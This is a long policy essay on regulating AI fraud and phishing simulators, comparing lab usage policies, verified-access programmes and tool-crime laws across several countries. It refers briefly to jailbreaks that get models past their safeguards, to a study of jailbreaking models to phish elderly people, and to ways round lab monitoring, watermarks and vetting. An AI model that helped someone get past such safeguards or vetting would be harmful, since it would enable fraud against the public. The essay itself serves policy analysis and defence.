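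A customer can get around limits on email addresses by copying a good message out of the simulator and sending it from somewhere else. A live AI caller is easier to restrict because its usefulness depends on its replies, and it can reply only while connected to the vendor's system. Limits on phone numbers therefore protect strangers better than limits on email addresses, even though the caller is the more dangerous product.

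### Logs and marks in the audio

Logs let a vendor detect and trace misuse. OpenAI's automated systems monitor traffic to its most capable cybersecurity models and may suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend just the user responsible, after a human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. A vendor that sends thousands of customers' requests through one account therefore has a strong commercial reason to give each customer an identifier.

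There is evidence that labs catch some fraudsters this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes bans on a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and on a scam network that apparently operated from Cambodia. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI announced bans on romance scammers and on accounts that posed as law firms and US officials. These reports don't show how many offenders OpenAI missed. All 34 scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI were using ChatGPT every day, so the number could be large. OpenAI also noticed more offenders using several companies' models, and if one company bans them, they may just switch to another.

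Keeping logs also conflicts with privacy. The Alania-2 developers delete uploaded recordings seven days after training. This is sensible for voice data, but if a victim complained a month later, an investigator would have the customer's consent statement and no original recording to compare it with.

A watermark, a signal in the audio that people can't hear but software can detect, could help the person who receives the call. *Alania-2* reports labelling every response as AI-generated but not yet adding a watermark. A label attached to a file is lost when someone plays the sound over a phone line, but a watermark may survive. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes consent procedures, watermarks and tracking of a recording's origin as safeguards developers are still exploring. Simulation vendors have little reason to leave out a watermark, since an inaudible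 signal would not spoil a test of staff. It would protect the public only if phone companies or banks checked calls for it, and a thief with a copy of the model could probably turn the watermark off.

### What the labs' rules say about phishing tests

Vendors that use a commercial model must also follow the lab's rules, and the rules are unclear about the authorised deception of people.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers social engineering in two places. One section forbids breaking into computer systems without permission, including by social engineering, but exempts testing that the system's owner has authorised. Another forbids generating content for scams, phishing or social engineering, and has no such exemption. An employer's phishing test therefore falls under both the first section's exemption and the second section's ban. A vendor could argue that a test with the employer's consent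 isn't fraud. Anthropic probably intends that reading, but the policy doesn't state it.

Anthropic also requires AI agents that deal directly with outside users to disclose at the start that they are AI. If an employee who answers a test call counts as an outside user, the AI caller would have to make this disclosure, which would undermine the test.

OpenAI's rules are broader. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation, and the use of a person's voice without consent where it could mislead. They contain no general exception for testing, but OpenAI may grant an exception to a particular partner after considering the use and its safeguards. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans phishing and scams, but the company may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit clearly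 outweighs the harm. Google's wording is the most permissive of the three for a phishing trainer, though the trainer can't know in advance whether Google will grant an exception.

The labs' automated filters draw the lines differently from their policies. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups according to risk. The steps of a single phishing test fall into several of them:

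- Security awareness training is benign.
- Gathering public information about people is low-risk, though the filter may still block it.
- Using phishing to deliver malware is prohibited.
- Fraud and social engineering without malware fall outside these filters altogether.

Anthropic says separate filters block some of the activities in the last group and that it considers others harmless, but it doesn't specify which. So the payload largely determines how the filters treat an activity. They may be more likely to flag a fake email that installs a harmless test program than a call that persuades someone to hand over their savings.

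### Who qualifies for verified access

Each of the three labs runs a verified-access programme, a form of managed access that gives approved security workers stronger models or fewer refusals. The labs publish much more about who they accept than simulation vendors usually do, but all three programmes deal mainly with attacks on software.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company revised in October, has three tiers. Individuals can get only the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks and allows up to 75 users. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids.

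An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single credential, such as a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. These credentials are good signs that testers can break into computers professionally, but they are little evidence that the testers know how to deceive a hospital's night staff without causing harm.

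Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and judges every application afresh, an impostor who applies ten times has about a 40% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reviewer who knows about earlier applications should do much better, so a vendor that copies the rule should also keep records of refusals.

Approval changes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. The usage policy still applies in full, so even an approved red team can't be sure whether it may write a fake message from the HR department.

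Anthropic also requires simulation vendors to get separate approval for each service, because they work for customers. It accepts applications for managed services, in which the vendor's staff review everything before the customer sees it, and for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. A vendor whose staff write and check email templates could fit these rules, but an AI caller doesn't clearly fit, because nobody can review each line before the employee hears it. Vendors that don't need relaxed safeguards can stay out of the programme, but then the ordinary filters apply.

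Anthropic admitted at least one simulation vendor under the earlier rules. IRONSCALES (2026) announced in May that Anthropic had verified it, and that its simulation software could now use the model to research each customer's organisation as a real attacker would. The press release gives no detail of what Anthropic examined, but it shows that the programme has extended to phishing simulation in practice, even if its rules don't say so.

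OpenAI divides its Daybreak programme into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for advanced authorised testing. Only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The participant terms, which use the programme's older name, Trusted Access for Cyber, list social engineering as a form of abuse but exempt authorised testing and red-team planning that gives no practical help to abusers. Users must still follow OpenAI's general usage policies, which ban deceit and impersonation without exempting tests. The extra terms for government users forbid phishing and also make no exception for tests, so on a plain reading an agency couldn't use that access to write a phishing test for its own staff.

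Google's programme, Fairwind, is the most closely tied to software. Flynn (2026) announced it in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with more than 650 partners and a model that specialises in finding and fixing flaws in code. Governments, operators of essential services and large technology platforms have priority. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company also checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. The programme's terms allow "authorized threat simulation" but do not mention fraud.

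| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | No content for phishing, scams or social engineering | No deceit, fraud, scams or impersonation | No phishing, fraud, scams or deceptive impersonation |
| Exception | Authorised testing of computer systems, in a separate section | Case by case, for particular partners | Possible on educational, scientific or public-benefit grounds |
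| Verified access | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
| Work for outside customers | Separate approval for each service | Not under Daybreak; a partner programme exists | Partners may not share or resell access |
| Deceiving people in a test | General ban still applies | General ban still applies, despite an exemption in Daybreak's own abuse rule | No specific rule |

Anthropic also has a verification programme for life sciences, so this approach is not limited to computer security. A similar programme for fraud testing could ask for what current programmes leave out, such as proof that the customer employs the targets, a plan for telling the targets about the test afterwards, and signed consent from anyone whose voice the tool copies.

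### Fraud in the labs' safety frameworks

In addition to usage policies for customers, AI labs have safety frameworks for themselves, which set out which abilities in a new model require extra protection. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, the company rates its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber one level lower, at High, and those ratings trigger the automated monitoring described above. A model that was very good at persuading people to send money would not receive a cybersecurity rating for that ability.

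The labs have moved in different directions on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold is aimed at models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Anthropic also has thresholds for harmful manipulation, and it used the influence campaign to check Mythos 5.1 against one of them.

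A threshold for manipulation is more relevant to fraud than one for hacking, but like the pathogen rules, it is designed to catch a single large harm and can miss thousands of small thefts. Labs could address this by testing models on fraud directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done, and by estimating the total losses a criminal could cause.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that comes close to measuring what such a review would need. It rates jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, from 0 to 4. One of its four scores is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, which amounts to marginal uplift. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. Getting a model to find it that December, before other tools could, would have counted as a serious gain, but the gain is now zero because every scanner detects it.

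The scale covers only cybersecurity and would need changing before anyone used it for fraud. It gives most weight to helping experts, but the earlier estimates suggest that a stolen simulator would help someone who can't program far more than a gang that could build its own.

### What a company can't take back, and who checks the company

All of these controls depend on the tool staying on the company's computers. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't cut off access, read the holder's logs or add a watermark. The Alania-2 developers keep these options by not releasing the model's weights. Researchers approved to download the cloned speech from *HEAR Who Said What* must accept an agreement on its use, but the agreement can't prevent a leak, only allow penalties after one.

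OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models, partly because a new model can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards. The ban may not cover fraud simulators. Tan and colleagues trained ScamGPT-J on conversations written by ChatGPT, but it imitates scammers and would hardly compete with ChatGPT.

Strict rules can also push honest testers towards models that no lab controls. If a commercial model won't write a convincing test email, a vendor can run a downloaded one, as Czybik and colleagues did for their field test. No lab would then monitor the vendor's requests, and an intruder could steal the model as well as the templates. An unclear policy on phishing tests may therefore reduce the lab's own risk but increase the risk to others.

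The other weakness is that the company reviewing customers also earns money from them. A voice-cloning firm that demands proof of consent loses sales to one that only asks customers to tick a box, just as careful DNA suppliers lose orders to careless ones. Losing a single security firm matters less to an AI lab, and a public scandal could cost the lab more than the subscription is worth. But OpenAI sells its own red-team software as part of Daybreak while deciding which other security firms get its less restricted models, which is a conflict of interest even if OpenAI never acts on it.

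Outsiders can't easily see how well the companies decide who gets access. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI reserves similar powers, and its support staff can't tell rejected individuals which checks they failed. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who wants to measure how readily its models help a scammer might need the company's permission first. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the invitation doesn't cover fraud.

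Verification is becoming a selling point. In its press release, IRONSCALES advised buyers to ask whether other email security vendors had a lab's approval. That approval is one company's decision to trust a paying client with its cybersecurity features, though a customer might reasonably take it as an outside certificate of safety.

Anthropic examines every application for Specialized Access, the top level of its programme, together with the US government, which serves as an independent reviewer. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also explained that, when deciding whether to turn an organisation away, the company considers whether someone could divert the capability or force the organisation to hand it over, and whom the work is ultimately for. Those questions would apply equally well to an AI caller aimed at a bank's staff, but the joint review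 with the government covers only attacks on systems such as aircraft controls, power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

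## What the law already requires of attack tools

Several countries punish people who make or supply tools for crime, and those laws apply to simulation vendors whether or not anyone reviews their products. Other public rules govern who may test a bank's defences, which software may cross a border, and when a caller must disclose the use of AI, though none of these laws or rules was written with fraud simulators in mind.

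### The Budapest Convention

The main international rule on hacking tools is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention. Members must make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" to commit any of four offences: illegal access to a computer, illegal interception, damaging data and disrupting a system. The same applies to passwords and access codes.

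A prosecutor has to prove that the tool's main purpose is criminal and that the supplier directly intended somebody to use it for one of the four offences. According to the official explanatory report, the drafters rejected a rule limited to tools built exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that a tool met that description. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool and relied on intent alone. They expected the rule they chose to exclude most dual-use tools. As a backup, a separate paragraph exempts anyone who makes or supplies a tool for a lawful purpose such as authorised testing.

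Article 6 of the Budapest Convention mostly does not cover fraud simulators, because it applies to tools for committing four offences, all of them attacks on computers or data. Computer-related fraud is a separate offence under Article 8, and even that article covers only losses caused by manipulating data or a computer system. It does not cover a caller who talks a bookkeeper into making a transfer.

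A simulator that collects passwords comes closer to the offence, since a stolen password can lead to illegal access. Its vendor would still lack the required intent. But a vendor's employee who sold the passwords that staff had typed into test pages, intending the buyer to use them, would commit the offence. Members may opt out of much of Article 6, but they must still punish the sale of passwords.

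Under Article 12, the vendor could also be liable for an offence that an employee commits for the company's benefit, if poor supervision made the offence possible. This might cover a sales manager who knowingly helps a gang steal data to meet a target, but it wouldn't cover a thief who copies the software for private gain.

### Britain's two tool offences

British law goes further than the treaty. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for unauthorised access or for impairing a computer, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. An article can be a program or any electronic data, according to the earlier version of the section reproduced in UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*. The section does not require the article to be designed for crime, and the offences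 as worded contain no exemption for testing, so a vendor's protection depends on what it intends and believes.

The word "likely" matters a great deal for tools that spread as files. Suppose 1% of the people who obtain a password-collecting simulator would use it to break into accounts. A copy licensed to a single customer has a 1% chance of misuse, which is too low to call likely. If a researcher posts the same program online and 1,000 people download it, the chance that at least one misuses it is above 99.9%. The wording does not settle whether a court should assess the posted file as a whole or each download separately.

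Guidance for UK prosecutors, first issued around the start of 2008, tried to reassure the security industry. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, it told prosecutors to ask whether the author had given the tool to a "closed and vetted list" of security professionals or posted it openly, and whether the tool had a legitimate purpose, many users and a commercial seller. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported a stricter test, under which prosecutors should be able to show that the author had developed the tool "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of computer crime. Almost no simulator would meet the "sole purpose" part of that test, which is narrower than "primarily".

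The question about commercial sale suits a company like KnowBe4 much better than Gophish's developer. A commenter on *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, quoted the question and called it "mindbogglingly stupid" given how much security software is open source. The Crown Prosecution Service has since updated the guidance, which still reminds prosecutors that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses. However, the guidance only affects the decision to prosecute and doesn't change the offence.

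The Fraud Act 2006 is the closest fit for a fraud simulator because it covers fraud of any kind, by computer or otherwise. Under section 7, *Making or supplying articles for use in frauds*, it is an offence to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. The official notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) give the example of someone who makes devices that cause electricity meters to under-record. The maker's knowledge is easy to prove in that case because the device has no honest use.

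A simulator is harder to classify. Its maker designs it to imitate fraud, but a test that the employer has authorised and in which nobody loses anything is not fraud. Because the tool isn't designed for fraud, a vendor that sells it to a real employer can't know that it is. The word "adapted" would cover somebody who replaced the tool's harmless landing page with one that kept victims' bank details and then passed the tool on.

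Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used to commit an offence under that Act. Section 7 of the Fraud Act has no equivalent. Suppose a vendor suspects that a new customer is a front for a gang, but makes the sale without asking questions. If the gang uses the calls to take over email accounts, the vendor may have committed the section 3A offence. If the gang uses them to persuade pensioners to transfer their savings, the vendor's suspicion does not satisfy section 7, although the victims may lose more. The Serious Crime Act 2007 narrows this gap by punishing people who assist an offence believing that someone will commit it, but this is still a stronger belief than thinking the offence likely.

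Section 6 covers possession and carries a maximum sentence of five years. According to Solicitors Journal, the person who has the article need not be the one who uses it, as long as somebody will use it for fraud. So police who found a stolen simulator on a gang member's laptop, along with a list of targets, could bring a case before anyone had lost money.

### Germany's hacker paragraph

Germany implemented the Budapest rule in 2007 with § 202c of its Criminal Code, often called the hacker paragraph. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was originally one year and is now two (lexmea, *§ 202c StGB*).

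Security professionals feared that the law would make their work illegal, and three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One ran a company that did penetration tests, sometimes with malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave students security tools and let anyone download them from a personal website. The professor assumed that a few students misused the tools, and the professor had heard of cases. The third used Linux software that included a network scanner.

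The Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear the complaints because the law did not cover what the three complainants were doing. Its decision, *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), considers the tool and the person separately. On the tool, the judges held that a program does not have a criminal "purpose" merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have made or modified it in order to commit these offences, and that intention must be visible from outside, either in the program's construction or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. The offence therefore does not cover dual-use tools, so it did not apply to the professor or the Linux user.

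The testing company also used real malware, so the court considered its intent. The court applied the prevailing view that a supplier who expects a crime and accepts it has the necessary intent, even without wanting the crime. The company faced no liability because its clients had agreed to the tests, which made the planned access authorised. The judges recommended documenting each client's permission. They added that even a well-meaning owner of malware could be liable for passing it to people who might not be trustworthy, and that posting it freely online could be evidence of intent.

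This rule is generous to simulation vendors. If a vendor honestly builds and sells its product for testing, only the tool's purpose counts under § 202c, not the vendor's private doubts about a customer. Marketing could change the result, because an identical program advertised on a fraud forum would have a visible criminal purpose.

The ruling did not end the uncertainty. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society, argue that the ban on hacking tools mainly stops well-meaning researchers, since criminals use the tools anyway. Their account of the law leaves out the court's exclusion of dual-use tools from the ban, but they may be right about how researchers behave. They write that volunteers who find security holes often report them to a government office or a hackers' association because they fear prosecution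 if they contact the company directly.

Permission under the legal exception can also be hard to get. Petersen and colleagues describe an independent researcher who asked companies for permission to test their products. Only 15% of the companies replied, and about 13% allowed testing without restrictions. An employer can more easily agree to a phishing test on its own staff, but if the test email imitates the employer's bank, the bank has not given permission.

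A draft law from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024), would have defined when access to data does not count as unauthorised. It would not have changed § 202c, as Kipker pointed out in *The new cybercriminal law*. The present coalition has promised legal certainty for security researchers, but in August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still asking for the reform.

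The table compares the tool offences. The last column concerns a simulator that persuades people to send money without accessing their accounts.

| Rule | What prosecutors must show about the supplier | A tool that only talks people into paying |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Direct intent that someone use a mainly criminal tool for a computer offence | Outside |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intent, or belief that a computer offence is likely | Outside |
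| Fraud Act, section 7 | Knowledge that the tool is designed or adapted for fraud, or intent that someone use it for fraud | Covered |
| German Criminal Code, § 202c | A program made to steal data, and at least acceptance that someone will use it for that | Outside |

Germany has a separate tool offence for computer fraud, but like Article 8 of the Convention, it concerns interference with data processing. Deceiving a person over the telephone is ordinary fraud, and German law has no matching tool offence for that.

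### The Rytr case in the United States

A supplier can be liable under American consumer law without a criminal trial. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and since at least the 1960s courts have accepted that a company can violate the ban by giving others the means to deceive. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability.

In September 2024 the FTC used the theory against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. One feature wrote customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* summarises the accusation as supplying a product that let users generate false and deceptive content. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from offering any service for writing reviews.

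The FTC withdrew the ban after a year, on 22 December 2025 (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*), after the White House told the agency to look for past orders that burdened AI. Two Republican commissioners made the decision while the other three seats were empty (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). One of them, Chairman Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the original case. Rytr agreed to the withdrawal.

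The reasons, in the Federal Trade Commission's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, are useful to anyone who sells a simulator. The commissioners listed three situations in which the theory had worked before:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that a seller then uses on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive consumers.

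The commissioners found that Rytr fitted none of these. Its tool also produced honest first drafts, and the FTC had never alleged that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners reasoned that the logic of the original case would also have made pencil and typewriter makers liable.

Unlike a pencil maker, a simulation vendor writes the deceptive messages itself. If a customer used the vendor's templates on the public, the first situation would fit better than it did for Rytr. The second probably wouldn't apply, since the commissioners thought it plainly wrong to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use. The remaining test is knowledge, and "reason to know" is easier to meet than any of the British or German tests. A vendor that ignored complaints from strangers about a customer's test calls might well meet it.

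The older cases still stand because the withdrawal of a settlement is not a court ruling, and a later commission could use them differently. For now, the agency has made clear that possible misuse is not enough.

The FTC also has an impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024 and prohibits falsely posing as a government body or a business. That February, the agency had proposed protecting individuals too, and making suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that customers would use their product for impersonation, but the rule that took effect included neither provision. It therefore covers a fraudster who poses as a bank, but not one who poses as someone's grandson, and it doesn't cover the supplier of the voice-cloning tool. The rule has no express exception for phishing tests that use a real company's name, though a harmless test would be an odd case for the agency to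 pursue.

### Who may attack, and who sees the results

Under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, Singapore licenses businesses that sell penetration testing instead of reviewing their tools. The requirement began in 2022, and working without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$50,000 or up to two years in prison. A company's senior officers must be fit and proper people. For each job, the company must record the client, the staff involved, the date and the kind of service, and keep the records for three years.

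The Act's definition of penetration testing includes using social engineering to find out how vulnerable an organisation is. A consultancy that phones a client's staff while posing as the IT department therefore appears to need a licence. It is less clear whether a company needs one if it only rents out software that customers use to test themselves. The findings belong to the client, and the licensing authority learns about an engagement only if it asks for the records.

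The European Union supervises individual tests much more closely, but only in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select the banks and other financial firms whose failure would matter most. At least every three years, each must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates the methods of attackers likely to target that firm. The red team attacks the live systems behind the firm's critical functions.

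The bank tells a small internal control team about the exercise, but not the staff who defend its systems. The authority approves the scope before testing starts. Testers need good references, proven expertise, insurance for damage they might cause, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. The largest banks must hire external testers. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, long enough for a slow campaign of phishing and phone calls.

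After the test, the bank and its testers give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. The authority issues a certificate that other EU countries accept, so a bank operating in several countries need not repeat the test in each. The detailed findings remain confidential. If the red team discovers a new way to persuade bank staff to ignore a callback rule, there is no procedure for sharing it with other banks.

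DORA is the strongest existing model for supervised deception because an independent authority sees the plan before the attack and the results after it. But that authority approves a test at one bank, and DORA gives no one oversight of what the vendor later does with the same simulator.

### Defining intrusion software too broadly

Export rules show how badly a definition can go wrong. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Each country writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for intrusion software to the controls, mainly because surveillance companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

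The controls defined intrusion software as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections and that extracts or changes data or alters how a program runs. They covered systems for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

This definition may have sounded like spyware to a diplomat, but it also described the ordinary work of security researchers. A working demonstration of a flaw often has to get past a protection and change how a program runs. Explaining such a demonstration to a software maker abroad, or discussing it with a colleague of another nationality, could therefore count as exporting technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015 to apply the controls, many security companies and researchers objected that it would delay repairs to the flaws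 that spyware exploits. The government dropped the draft and sought to renegotiate the controls with the agreement's other members.

In December 2017 the members revised the text, replacing the vague word "operation" with "command and control" and exempting technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to an attack. The United States issued its own version in 2021, eight years after the original entry.

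The original definition described what the software did, and attackers and defenders do many of the same things. A rule on fraud simulators could repeat this mistake. If it covered any system that produces deceptive messages, a bank might need approval to send a foreign detection company test scams it had generated with a chatbot. The members solved the problem by exempting defensive uses of the technology, without finding a perfect definition of spyware. Similar exemptions for fraud tools would cover sending samples to detection companies and warning a firm that criminals are impersonating it.

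Even the broad 2013 definition would not have covered most fraud simulators, because a phone call that fools an accountant does not defeat a device's protections or alter a program.

### Rules on synthetic voices and video

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on deceptive synthetic media, and its disclosure rules create a problem for honest testers. Under Article 50, due to apply from 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Both disclosures must come by the first interaction or exposure, so telling people after a test call would be too late.

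The Act has exceptions for systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, but none for an employer's phishing test. A vendor could argue that testing staff prevents fraud, but the employer's permission isn't legal authorisation. A bank has a better argument when DORA requires the test, though DORA doesn't mention AI callers. On a plain reading, a covert AI call to a company's staff in Paris breaks the disclosure rule, while a human tester could make the same call without breaking it.

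The Act does not cover systems built and used solely for scientific research. A university team could therefore run a covert voice trial if its ethics board approved, while a commercial vendor could not. This is strange if the concern is capability transfer, because the university is more likely to publish its method.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A simulation that ends harmlessly shouldn't fall under this ban. Using a stolen copy to commit fraud would, but the fraudster already faces prison for the fraud.

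The United States has no general federal law on deceptive AI media, but older law covers some of it. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. Calls to mobile phones that use such a voice generally require the consent of the person called. An employer's consent might therefore not be enough when a simulator calls staff on their own phones, so CanIPhish's double opt-in seems a sensible legal protection as well as a courtesy.

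Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is more like a tool offence, because it makes people liable for supplying software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A simulator that clones only consenting executives should be safe, but a cloning service that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent might face a dispute over whether its primary function is unauthorised cloning. Britain relies mainly on general offences such as those in the Fraud Act, which apply to a cloned voice as they would to a forged letter.

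### Where the rules stop

Suppose a vendor in an EU country sells AI test calls only to verified employers, but stores its scripts and tuned model badly, and a gang copies both. The gang has committed a crime, but the vendor has not committed any of the tool offences, because it neither wanted nor expected this to happen. Data protection law would require the vendor to secure its recordings of employees and cloned voices, and to report their loss, because these are personal data. It would normally impose no such duty for the scripts, or for the model's weights unless they contained personal data, even though the scripts and weights would be the most useful parts for defrauding strangers.

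A researcher who posts a similar system online for honest reasons is in much the same position, though section 3A might apply in Britain if the system collects passwords. Singapore's licence applies to those who sell tests and DORA to the financial firms that undergo them, so neither gives anyone authority over the release.

None of these rules measures marginal uplift either. A court considers what the maker intended, and a bank supervisor considers whether the test is safe for the bank. If both makers had legitimate intentions, the law treats a tool that cuts the cost of fraud by 90% the same as a folder of old phishing emails.

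The exceptions for honest testers also differ from rule to rule, so a vendor could comply with every criminal law described here and still not know whether its ordinary product is legal in Paris.

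## Should makers of fraud simulators face mandatory review?

No existing law requires anyone to check how useful a fraud simulator would be to criminals. Governments could require an outside review before release, rely on voluntary norms about what to publish, control access and make vendors liable for losses, or add no duty at all. Nobody appears to have publicly argued for applying any of these options to fraud simulators, so the arguments come from writing about AI models or hacking tools in general and need some adapting.

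### Outside review before release

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that research on large language models belongs under "dual use research of concern", the framework behind American rules on pathogen experiments. They rewrite its seven categories for AI. The category for a germ that infects new hosts becomes one for a technology that more people can misuse, with cheaper spear phishing as an example. They are less sure about making oversight mandatory, and say that voluntary commitments or an industry body might be enough.

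Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, discuss AI agents that break into computers for testing, which are relatively similar to fraud simulators. They suggest review boards with a specific mandate to judge, before publication, how a new security model might spread. But in their final recommendations, they ask only that journals and conferences require a misuse assessment. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) goes further and proposes review before publication by bodies with veto power. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that funders and institutions might require tests before deployment, limits on capabilities and audit logs for AI agents that can use hacking tools.

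In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the most powerful models focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Both the federal draft and these state laws concentrate on companies that make AI models, so a small vendor that builds a fraud simulator around somebody else's model could escape them.

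### Voluntary norms

Security professionals have argued for years about whether to publish attack tools, and mostly let each author decide. Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, argues for restraint because most intruders now use publicly released tools instead of having to develop their own. Others reply that red teams need good tools to convince defenders that a threat is serious. Miessler credits this point to the researcher Amit Serper in *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*.

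AI has made some people more cautious about sharing attack techniques. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks on clients, used to think that sharing among professionals usually did more good than harm. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Fussell doubts that this will last, because AI models learn from published techniques and help unskilled people use them. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private, vetted groups.

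The best evidence on voluntary norms is discouraging. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, later updated) reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into systems. Researchers acknowledged that criminals might misuse their work in 57% of the papers, but reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. They published the code in 39% and withheld or restricted it for security reasons in 7%. In 91%, they described how they had protected their own laboratory from the agent. The study counts only what researchers reported, so some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. Fraud researchers may also be more careful, since the Heiding, Gressel and Czybik teams all withheld or restricted their code, but nobody has done a similar count for fraud papers.

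Conferences now add some pressure, since six leading security conferences can reject papers that fail their ethics rules. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) reports interviews with 20 researchers, some of whom had chaired conferences or ethics committees. The committees can only recommend rejection. They see work only after the research is finished, and usually only if a reviewer has flagged the paper. One interviewee had seen one leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

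A service that offered authors early ethical advice closed, partly because few people used it. Hantke and colleagues also quote the view that the papers with the most ethical problems are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". Researchers who don't see a problem would not volunteer for a review, which is a good reason to make it compulsory. But a conference has no influence over a vendor that never submits papers.

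### Access controls and liability

Happe and colleagues generally favour models that anyone can download, but they make an exception for those with offensive abilities. They say developers should keep these on their own servers and check each customer's identity. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly supports studying AI attacks only in secure, well-governed settings. It argues for allowing this research because defenders who avoid it may be unprepared for AI attacks by criminals.

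The proposal most directly about fraud comes from *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), which reports that AI-written phishing emails compromised 12 of 108 older people in a test. It suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse, and perhaps making them liable for losses from inadequate safety measures. Applying this to simulation vendors would make careless ones pay without delaying any product.

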